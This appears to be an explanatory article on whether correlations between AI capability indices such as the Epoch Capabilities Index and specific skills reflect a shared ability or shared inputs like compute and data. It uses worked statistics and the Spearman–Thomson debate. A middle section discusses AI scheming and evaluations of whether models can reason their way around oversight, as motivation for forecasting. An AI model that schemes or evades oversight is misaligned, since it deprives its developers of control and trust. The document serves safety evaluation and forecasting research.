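# Common-cause confounding in correlations between AI capability indices and specific skills

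## Capability indices, specific skills and the question of what a correlation means

A common cause, or confounder, is a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. This is a large problem in AI research because newer models score higher than older ones on almost every test. A score for one specific skill, such as planning a long task or knowing facts about one's own situation, therefore usually correlates strongly with an index of general capability. A single underlying ability may drive both. Alternatively, each new release tends to get more computing power, more training data, better algorithms and more effort from its developer, and these shared inputs could improve many separate skills at once. Release date is a rough proxy for all of these inputs.

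The difference matters in practice because some people use the index to estimate when models will acquire new skills, including ones that would help a model scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing aligned).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji and colleagues, gives the usual definition: one or more datasets plus a metric, which a research community takes to represent some task or set of abilities and adopts as a shared way to compare methods. GSM8K, for instance, is a collection of school-level maths word problems, and its metric is the percentage a model gets right. It takes further judgement to decide whether that percentage represents mathematical reasoning or something narrower. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the field, notes that AI providers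 may also run benchmarks regularly during development to track performance, so developers can see a weak score and adjust the model to improve it.

A single benchmark is useful for comparing AI models only for a short time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The GSM8K score leaves almost no room to measure improvement over GPT-4, and the mock AIME score is too low to distinguish GPT-4 from far weaker models. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

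A capability index avoids this problem by summarising a model's scores on many benchmarks in one number. The main example here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

The data form a mostly empty table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the table's 6,802 cells were empty. The collection has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports an ECI for 264 models. Before fitting the index, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, so that the best attainable score counts as one. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

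Next comes an assumption about where scores come from. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them through an S-shaped curve:

$$\textrm{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens towards zero far below that point and towards 100% far above it. The slope sets how fast the score rises in between. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

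The blanks in the table don't matter as long as enough models have taken more than one test. Suppose two invented benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. The formula then places P 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below that of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model Q has never taken X, but it scores 50% on Y, which places it level with Y's difficulty, 10 points above P and 20 above the difficulty of X. Its expected score on X is therefore 88%. P's scores put the two benchmarks on the same scale, and chains of such overlaps can connect a 2023 model to a 2026 one even if they share no test.

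No set of values fits real, noisy scores exactly. Ho and colleagues looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors; Epoch now uses a Bayesian version that returns a range of plausible values for each. Neither version can determine the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by arbitrarily setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between capability scores are meaningful.

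The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute figures. This is an advantage because the method does not assume that the index rises over time, so any rise comes from the data. But leaving out these figures does not protect against confounding. If more compute raised every score in the table, the index would rise with compute even though the fit does not use compute figures.

The existence of the index does not show that models have one general ability, because its formula allows only one ability score, *C*, per model. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it measures "a broad, underlying capability", but warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their domain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch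 Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four abilities per model, so its fitting program estimates four.

### Correlation and variance explained

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns of numbers move together. The Pearson coefficient, usually written *r*, runs from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

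Here *x* might be the index, *y* the score on a skill test, and the barred letters their averages. The top of the fraction grows when models above average on one column are also above average on the other. The bottom cancels the units, so the arbitrary scale of the ECI does no harm. Five invented models will do as an example:

| Model | Index | Skill score | Skill predicted from index | Left over |
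|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| B | 135 | 10 | 22 | −12 |
| C | 140 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 145 | 50 | 38 | +12 |
| E | 150 | 40 | 46 | −6 |

The numerator is 400 and the denominator is the square root of 250 × 1,000, which is 500, so *r* is 0.8.

The fourth column holds the predictions of the straight line that best fits the five points. The squared distances of the skill scores from their average add up to 1,000. The squared leftovers, the differences between the actual and predicted scores, add up to 360. The line has therefore removed 64% of the variation, which is the correlation of 0.8 squared. Statisticians call this the variance explained, or *R*². Predicting the index from the skill also gives 64%, so "explained" does not imply that one causes the other. A correlation of 0.8 still leaves more than a third of the variation in the skill unexplained.

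A rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, applies the same formula to the models' positions in each column and ignores the distances between them. In the table it is also 0.8. The two measures differ when the relation always runs in one direction but is curved. If the five skill scores were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order would match the index perfectly and the rank correlation would be 1, while Pearson's *r* would be 0.93. Since benchmark scores follow S-curves, a gap between the two measures often reflects only the shape of the curve.

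An index can correlate with a skill test even without a common cause if the test is one of the benchmarks in the index, because the test is then partly correlated with itself. For example, the average of two uncorrelated tests with equal variance correlates at 0.71 with each of them. The effect shrinks as the number of benchmarks grows, but small home-made indices are vulnerable to it.

### Principal components and common factors

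A correlation compares two columns, but a table of benchmark scores may have dozens. Principal component analysis condenses them. The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as widely as possible, with a limit on the total size of the weights because larger weights would otherwise always increase the spread. That sum is the first principal component, and the weights are the tests' loadings.

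Two standardized tests that correlate at 0.8 have a total variance of 2. The first principal component weights them equally and has a variance of 1.8, or 90% of the total. The contrast between the two tests accounts for the remaining 10%. If the tests were uncorrelated, no direction would account for more than half. A large first component is therefore another way of describing test scores that rise and fall together.

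*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls the first principal component of a table of model scores the "G-factor", after the *g* of human intelligence research. A principal component summarises the observed scores, whereas a common factor in the strict sense is a hypothetical hidden variable assumed to produce them. With one common factor, each standardised score equals the factor multiplied by that test's loading, plus a part unique to that test, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

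If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor, their pairwise correlations will be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst who has only these correlations can recover every loading without observing the factor. For example, 0.72 times 0.63, divided by 0.56, is 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, 0.9.

The analyst cannot tell what the factor is, because the algebra is the same whether the hidden variable is an ability, a compute budget or the passage of time. From here on, "general factor" therefore means the one statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in a table of scores, which may not correspond to anything inside a model.

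### Common causes and mediators

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Age is the common cause, so the correlation should nearly disappear in a class where every child is exactly seven.

A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Rain makes a road wet, and a wet road lengthens braking distances. Among equally wet roads, the correlation between rain and braking distance should vanish, even though rain does affect braking. Holding a third variable fixed removes the correlation in both examples, but it exposes a coincidence in the first and blocks the real mechanism in the second. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of what causes what, which can't be read from the correlations alone.

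Compute, data, algorithms and developer effort might raise each of an AI model's skills separately, as age raises both shoe size and vocabulary in children. Alternatively, these inputs might raise a general ability that in turn raises the skills, which would make general ability a mediator between the inputs and each skill. In both cases, the index and the skill should rise together from release to release. An analyst who subtracts the effect of compute from both scores would remove a spurious correlation in the first case, but part of the real connection in the second. A mixture of the two is possible, and probably more likely than either pure case.

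### Three claims about one correlation

A strong correlation between an index and a skill tends to attract three different readings:

1. The skill has risen with the index so far.
2. The skill and the index express one ability.
3. The skill will go on rising with the index in future models. A skill that does this *tracks* general capability.

A correlation between a capability index and a specific skill across past models directly supports the claim that the two varied together in those models. The claim that a single ability underlies both needs more evidence, because shared inputs could produce the same correlation. Writers can easily move from the first claim to the second without that evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, takes the dominance of a single factor as strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. This is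 reasonable if the phrase refers to a statistical dimension, but more evidence is needed if it refers to an ability.

A skill can track a capability index for years if developers keep increasing all the inputs together, even if no shared ability underlies both. Conversely, a skill that draws on a general ability may stop tracking the index if developers start training against that skill in particular. The explanation for the correlation still affects how fragile a forecast based on the index is. If a skill rises only because its inputs arrive in the same releases as the inputs to other skills, it will stop tracking the index as soon as developers change which inputs they increase together.

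Some published series cannot settle the question. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and a chart of either against the general ECI would show the two rising together. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against drawing conclusions from this, because the method scales each domain index to rise at the same overall rate as the general index. Comparing the two can show only a model's relative strengths. For example, a model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at maths than its other scores would suggest.

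A mistaken forecast could do the most harm when it concerns scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming as covertness combined with misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. *SchemeArena* (2026) requires a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power, and its definition of hiding includes passing off actions as benign. Under both definitions, scheming is a behaviour, and a model would need certain skills to do it. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* describes tests for two proposed components, a model's reasoning about itself and its reasoning about what others know or believe, both in tasks where the model has to act. *Scheming in the wild* raises the possibility that models which get better at useful long-term planning will also get better at scheming.

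*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* bases a safety argument on such skills. It proposes five tests of whether a model can work out how to get around oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its deployment, and it argues that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The argument no longer applies once models begin to pass. A developer would like to know in advance when that will happen, and a capability index seems like a way to predict it. Anthropic (2026) used one such index, an internal version of the ECI, in the system card, or published safety report, for its Claude Mythos Preview model.

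The forecast takes two steps. Suppose that a line fitted through past models puts the passing mark on some stealth test at an ECI of 176. According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 stood at about 162 in June 2026, and the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, the frontier would reach 176 in June 2027. (At the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models, it would take 28 months.) People argue about the pace of the index, which anyone can check against new releases, but the mark of 176 depends entirely on stealth test scores tracking the ECI.

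Suppose stealth rose in past models because developers trained them on long tasks with real tools, and the same releases also happened to be better at mathematics and science. A developer that raised its index through mathematics alone could then reach 176 with a model that still failed the stealth test, and would take precautions earlier than necessary, at some expense. If a developer focused on long tasks instead, its model could pass the test at 165, when the forecast still put that point most of a year away.

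## How shared inputs produce correlation without a shared ability

Compute, data, algorithms and developer effort can each raise stealth and the ECI together, but they do so in different ways.

### What each input does to the scores

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Developers use more of it to train larger networks on more text. Because the text covers subjects as different as chemistry, French and Python, one training run improves the model at all of them. These skills can improve together without a general ability. Similarly, longer encyclopedias tend to have more on both beetles and bridges, so the amount of coverage of each would correlate strongly across encyclopedias of different sizes, even though knowing about beetles doesn't help with bridges. A larger network may also get better at something useful in every subject, such as keeping track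 of a long argument, but the rise in scores looks the same either way.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could also make their scores correlate without a shared mechanism. Overlap alone can't produce a correlation, because the models must also differ in some way. If every developer trained on an identical collection in an identical way, the data could not explain why one model beats another. But overlap does make different skills improve together, because a developer that gathers twice as much text gets more chemistry, French and Python in much the same proportions as its competitors did. The same paper counts the transformer, the network design behind these models, as a possible source of a more genuine general ability, but a design that all the models share can't explain the differences between them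 either.

New algorithms tend to reach many developers at around the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* divides models into periods by their main innovation. The period starting in April 2024 is defined by mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, and the next, starting in September 2024, by reasoning models. Models released after such a date are more likely to have the innovation than earlier models. Any two skills that benefit from it will therefore correlate in a sample that includes models from both before and after the date.

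Developer effort can raise scores on many benchmarks without improving any shared ability. Once a research group publishes a benchmark, developers can see what it tests and buy similar material, such as solved competition problems for a mathematics benchmark or repaired bugs for a programming one. This is test-task preparation, which means training on material that resembles a test without containing its questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill at a task without any general capacity to reason. A developer that competes on twenty benchmarks has reason to buy material for all twenty, and a year later it may have a larger budget for each. The budget is then a common cause, and the twenty scores rise together even if each purchase helps with only one of them. Developers could do little of this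 preparation for a stealth test that a safety team keeps private.

Release date serves as a proxy for compute and training data because it is public, while developers often keep the other two secret. The date itself has no effect on capability, so delaying a finished model's release by six months would not make it better at chemistry. It can also be a very inaccurate proxy. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 100 that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* derives from five benchmarks, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58.

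### Four explanations of a correlation of 0.90

Suppose that the inputs behind a release add up to one number, *t*. Let *A* be a model's index score and *B* its score on a planning test, both measured from their averages. If there is no shared ability, a causal diagram has one arrow from *t* to *A* and another from *t* to *B*, and nothing else connects the two scores:

$$A = t + u, \qquad B = t + v$$

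Here *u* and *v* are influences specific to each score, such as luck with particular questions, and are unrelated to *t* and to each other. In this invented example, *t* has a variance of 9 across all models, and *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 10. The scores vary together only through *t*, so their covariance (the average product of their distances from their means) is 9. The pooled correlation is 9/10, or 0.90.

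Among models with exactly the same *t*, only *u* and *v* vary, and the correlation is zero. Among models released close together, *t* still varies a little. If the variance of *t* among them is 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

Now put a general ability *g* between the input and the scores. Arrows run from *t* to *g*, and from *g* to both *A* and *B*. Another arrow runs into *g* from *e*, which stands for anything else that makes one model abler than another:

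$$g = t + e, \qquad A = g + u, \qquad B = g + v$$

With a variance of 8 for *t* and 1 for *e*, the ability has a variance of 9 and the pooled correlation is again 0.90. But *e* still varies among models with the same *t*, and it moves both scores. Their covariance is 1 and each has a variance of 2, so the correlation is 0.50. In the window where *t* has a variance of 0.25, it is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. (The fall from 0.90 comes from the narrow window, even though the ability is real, and studies of models released close together have to allow for this.)

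This seems to offer a good test: subtract the input and see whether a correlation remains. Unfortunately, the test fails in both directions.

Suppose there is no general ability, and *e* is a second input that nobody has measured, such as the quality of the training data. It affects *A* and *B* directly, because a model trained on better data learns more about planning and, separately, more of what the index covers. Then *A* = *t* + *e* + *u* and *B* = *t* + *e* + *v*. These are the same equations as for a general ability, with *g* written out in full, so the correlations are again 0.90, 0.50 and 0.56.

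Alternatively, suppose the general ability exists but depends only on *t*, so the arrows run from *t* to *g* and from *g* to the two scores. Since *g* equals *t*, with a variance of 9, the correlations are 0.90, zero and 0.20, the same as without a shared ability. Models with the same *t* have the same *g*, and an ability that doesn't vary among them can't make their two scores correlate, however heavily both tests rely on it.

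| What connects the two scores | All models | Same *t* | Similar *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, no shared ability | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One ability that depends only on the input | 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One ability that depends partly on the input | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two inputs, one of them unmeasured, no shared ability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Neither a zero nor a positive residual correlation therefore settles whether a general ability exists. Collecting more models would not help, because the equations for *t*, *A* and *B* are the same within each matching pair of rows. The explanations differ only in what would happen if someone intervened. If *g* is real, anything that raises it raises both scores, including a technique no developer has tried yet. Without *g*, a new technique raises only the scores it happens to affect.

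Analysts rarely have a group of models with identical inputs, so they usually estimate the residual correlation from all the models at once. The partial correlation formula does this with three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{AB \cdot t} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{At}\, r_{Bt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{At}^2)(1 - r_{Bt}^2)}}$$

The result is the correlation between what is left of *A* and *B* after fitting a straight line from *t* to each. The numerator subtracts the correlation that *t* alone would produce. With one input and no shared ability, *t* explains 90% of the variance in each score, so the numerator is 0.90 − 0.90 and the result is zero. With a shared ability that depends partly on *t*, *t* explains 80% of the variance in each score, so the result is (0.90 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.50.

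Substituting release date for *t* makes the answer less reliable. Suppose again that the scores share one input and no ability, and that release date equals *t* plus an error with variance 1. The date is then an excellent proxy, correlating with *t* at 0.95 and with each score at 0.90. Subtracting it still leaves a partial correlation of (0.90 − 0.81)/0.19, or 0.47, almost as high as the 0.50 that a real ability produced. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that real benchmark scores still correlate after subtracting release date. A general ability could explain that, but so could inputs that the date doesn't capture.

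Trade-offs can also hide an ability. A developer with a fixed budget might buy more planning data and less of everything else. For the ability that depends partly on *t*, we can model this trade-off by adding a term with a variance of 1 that raises *B* and lowers *A* by the same amount. Among models with the same *t*, the ability contributes +1 to the covariance and the trade-off contributes −1. The residual correlation is zero, although the ability differs from model to model and affects both scores.

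### Yule's nonsense correlations

In all four explanations, something affects both scores, but two trends can correlate without any such cause. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against getting such a correlation by chance with 46 observations were many millions to one.

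Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributes both declines to the progress of science, which would make science a common cause. He thought this was absurd. He also found time an unsatisfying explanation, because time itself is not a cause. He believed the correlation was a fluke that would disappear if the records covered a much longer period.

The significance test went wrong because it assumes independent observations. The proportion of church weddings in one year is close to the proportion in the year before, so 46 years of steady decline contain much less information than 46 independent observations would. Yule showed this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But a very short stretch of a wave is almost a straight line, so two such stretches correlate at nearly +1 if they slope the same way and nearly −1 if they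 slope in opposite directions. Among short stretches chosen at random, correlations near +1 and −1 are therefore the most common, although they are the furthest from the true value of zero.

He then tried series made from random numbers. The numbers showed no trend within samples of ten, but their running totals tended to drift up or down, and running totals of those totals drifted much more strongly. Two drifting series will usually correlate, positively if they drift in the same direction and negatively if they don't. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that for some series of this kind the measured correlation does not seem to settle on any value as more data is added, even when the series are independent.

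Two quantities can correlate without a common cause simply because both rise over time. The ECI of the best available model, for example, probably correlates at close to 1 with the age of any child born in 2023. Since most benchmark scores also rise, two skills with entirely separate causes could correlate nearly as well. Such a nonsense correlation gives no grounds for a forecast, whereas a correlation produced by shared inputs gives some, because those inputs are real common causes. A significance test that treats forty successive models as forty independent draws will overstate the evidence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* acknowledges that successive models are not independent, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones.

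### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

Psychologists faced a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them, and later described it as a kind of mental energy.

Spearman's case rested on the pattern of the correlations as well as their sign. If we add a fourth test with a loading of 0.6 to the three from earlier, which have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor, the first test correlates at 0.63 and 0.54 with the last two, and the second correlates with them at 0.56 and 0.48. The first test's correlations are both 1.125 times the second's. Spearman called a table with this pattern a hierarchy and took it as proof of a general factor. He expected narrower factors, each shared by only a few tests, to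 produce blocks of high correlations surrounded by low ones.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that this expectation holds only if the narrower factors don't overlap. He made his point with dice. Suppose that one test score is the total of some dice, and a second score is the total of a few of the same dice, left lying, plus some new ones. The correlation between the scores is

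$$r = \frac{\text{dice in common}}{\sqrt{\text{dice in first score} \times \text{dice in second score}}}$$

Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, so their correlation was 0.24. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so there was no general factor. Yet the correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a table that did have one. Thomson estimated that more than a thousand people would have to be tested to tell the two tables apart.

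He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each imaginary schoolboy. Spearman's criterion for a general factor required the columns of the correlation table to correlate with each other at close to 1 after a correction for sampling error. Only four pairs of columns were strong enough to qualify, but their average correlation was 1.04 (the correction can push the figure above 1), so the dice met the criterion.

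Thomson admitted that he had chosen the overlaps deliberately, but his later theory did not require this. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, unrelated elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and three tests use 810, 640 and 490 of them. The first two tests will have about 518 bonds in common, and Thomson's dice formula gives a correlation of 518/720, or 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56. A single general factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce exactly the same correlations.

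In a language model, the bonds might be thousands of small pieces of knowledge and technique, such as converting units, reading a table or closing a bracket. Programming and physics benchmarks would use different sets of these pieces, with plenty of overlap. Models with more training would have more of the pieces and do better on both.

Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not settle the matter. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised empirical objections to Thomson's bonds model. They pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should use few bonds, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability when the model predicts a general loss. The history of the dispute is also contested, and *A gaggle of g's* describes it as less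 a debate than a one-sided "fusillade" from Thomson and his supporters. But Thomson's mathematical point has held up. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of the bonds model and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Skills that help one another

A general factor can also appear because skills help each other grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes this explanation, called the mutualism model, which it borrows from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water quality, the plants and the fish may all be good because each supports the others, without any single quantity of lake health causing them all. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, which in turn make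 more efficient use of memory.

The model gives each skill *i* a level *x*, a growth rate *a* and a limit *K*, which depends on the resources available to that skill. A weight *M* sets how much each other skill *j* helps it:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

In this equation *t* is time. The first part describes growth that slows down as the skill approaches its limit. The second part adds the help from other skills, which lets the skill grow past that limit. Growth stops when

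$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 skills in 1,000 imaginary people. When the skills' limits were unrelated and the skills did not help each other, the correlations between skills were near zero and there was no general factor. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if one biological resource affected them all, the skills also correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well, even though the skills still did not help each other. A third simulation kept the limits unrelated but let the skills help each other slightly, with every *M* set to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor again fitted well.

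Solving the equation for 16 skills with these weights shows why:

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

The sum in brackets is the same for all of a person's skills, so people with a high sum tend to be good at everything. The formula implies a correlation of 0.51 between any two skills. But the sum is not an ability, since one person's may be high because of unusually high limits for memory and another's because of unusually high limits for language. The result also doesn't require every skill to help every other. It held when van der Maas and colleagues drew the weights at random and about 5% of them were negative, so that some skills hindered others.

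The evidence for mutualism in people is mixed. If skills start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other, the general factor should get stronger as children grow up. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this prediction in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of that rise seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. The paper concludes that its results fail to confirm mutualism, but notes important limitations.

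Language models could plausibly work this way even if people don't. The limits might correspond to the amount of training material for each skill, and the weights to how much learning one skill, such as programming, helps with another, such as mathematics. If so, a developer that trained its model on mathematics would also improve the model's other skills, but by less than past correlations suggest. In the simulation with 16 skills, people who are one point better than average at one skill are about half a point better at each of the others, but raising a single limit until its skill improves by one point improves each of the others by only a sixth of a point. A forecaster who applied the half-point relationship to that developer would expect about three times the actual improvement in the other skills.

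## Pooled correlations and factor analyses across model releases

A general ability, shared inputs and skills that help one another would all make test scores correlate strongly across models released over several years. Real scores do. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks from its collection and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One passage of the analysis swaps these two figures and another counts 17 benchmarks, but the newsletter version from Epoch AI agrees with the numbers given here.)

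Epoch concludes that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them. Squaring the correlations makes the gap look wider, with 62% of the variation in ranks shared within categories and 46% across them, but it is still much smaller than we'd expect if mathematics and coding had nothing in common. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why a small gap is a problem for the view that skills are separate. If a mathematics score predicted a history score as well as it predicted another mathematics score, we would have no reason to speak of mathematical ability instead of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

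Epoch warns that these figures depend on which models took each test. Its example is the time horizon measured by METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation between tests. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. These models are similar enough that two benchmarks can rank them differently. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench would therefore not show that following stories is less related to general capability than METR's tasks are.

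Pooling model generations can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose 15 models come in five generations of three, and every model scores higher on two tests than every model in the previous generation. Within each generation, the two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The rank correlation is then −1 within each generation but 0.93 across all 15 models.

### Overlap, small samples and selection

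Epoch also correlated each benchmark with the ECI. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. They are partly automatic, because the ECI uses each of these benchmarks as an input.

How much is automatic depends on the size of the index. Take an index that is the plain average of *k* standardised tests, with a correlation of *r* between every pair. One test's covariance with the total of all *k* is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where the 1 is the test's covariance with itself. The total has a variance of *k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation between a test and the index:

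$$r_{\text{test, index}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}}$$

With four tests and Epoch's median of 0.73 for *r*, a test's correlation with the index that includes it is 0.89. This falls to 0.81 if the index averages only the other three tests. The last column below gives the correlation for a test that is included in the index but uncorrelated with the other tests.

| Tests in the full index | Typical test, included | Typical test, left out | Unrelated test, included |
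|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

With 15 tests, overlap adds only about 0.02 to the correlation. Most of the rise from 0.73 comes from averaging, which cancels out the quirks of individual tests and would raise the correlation even if the index excluded the test being compared. But the ECI is not a plain average of 15 scores for every model. Some models have only four scores, so a single benchmark supplies much of the evidence behind their index values. The inflation in Epoch's 0.90 is therefore hard to estimate, though it can't account for most of the correlation.

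Leaving the skill test out of the index before correlating the two avoids this problem. Sometimes the index already excludes the test. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, METR's benchmarks were not inputs to the ECI at its launch, so a correlation between METR's time horizon and that version of the index would not have had this problem.

Small samples are a more serious weakness. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, swapping first and third place lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.6. If the five were independent draws, a measured correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.43 to 0.98. The median over all 105 pairs is less noisy than the correlation for any single pair, but the pairs reuse the same benchmarks and many of the same models, so their errors do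 not fully cancel.

Evaluators also choose which models to test. An Epoch staff member explained in the same discussion that Epoch AI prioritises frontier models and covers smaller ones less thoroughly. If evaluators test mainly the best model of each period, each model in the sample is both newer and better than the last. The models most likely to break this pattern are small or specialised, such as a recent coding model that knows little history, and evaluators tend to skip them. Developers may filter the sample too. Kearns points out that companies might release only models that do well in internal testing, so a model that was brilliant at mathematics but poor at everything else might never reach the public.

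Selection can also lower correlations, because an evaluator who tests only this year's best models gets a narrow range of abilities, as with Fiction.liveBench. The effect of selection on a pooled correlation therefore depends on whether the chosen models' release dates are spread out or close together.

### Burnham's deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, researcher Greg Burnham looked beyond pairs of benchmarks. He started from the release of Google's Gemini 3, which came with a table showing the model ahead on nineteen diverse benchmarks.

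Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. He filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. The first component, which he calls "general capability", accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks he lists, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

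Burnham then used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data of the same shape. A component no larger than its random counterpart is probably noise. Only the general component was clearly larger. One other was borderline, with positive weights on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Burnham could not make sense of this combination until he showed it to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

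He offers two explanations for the dominance of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at superficially unrelated tasks. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. In causal terms, general ability is a mediator in the deep world, while developer effort is a common cause in the contingent world.

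DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

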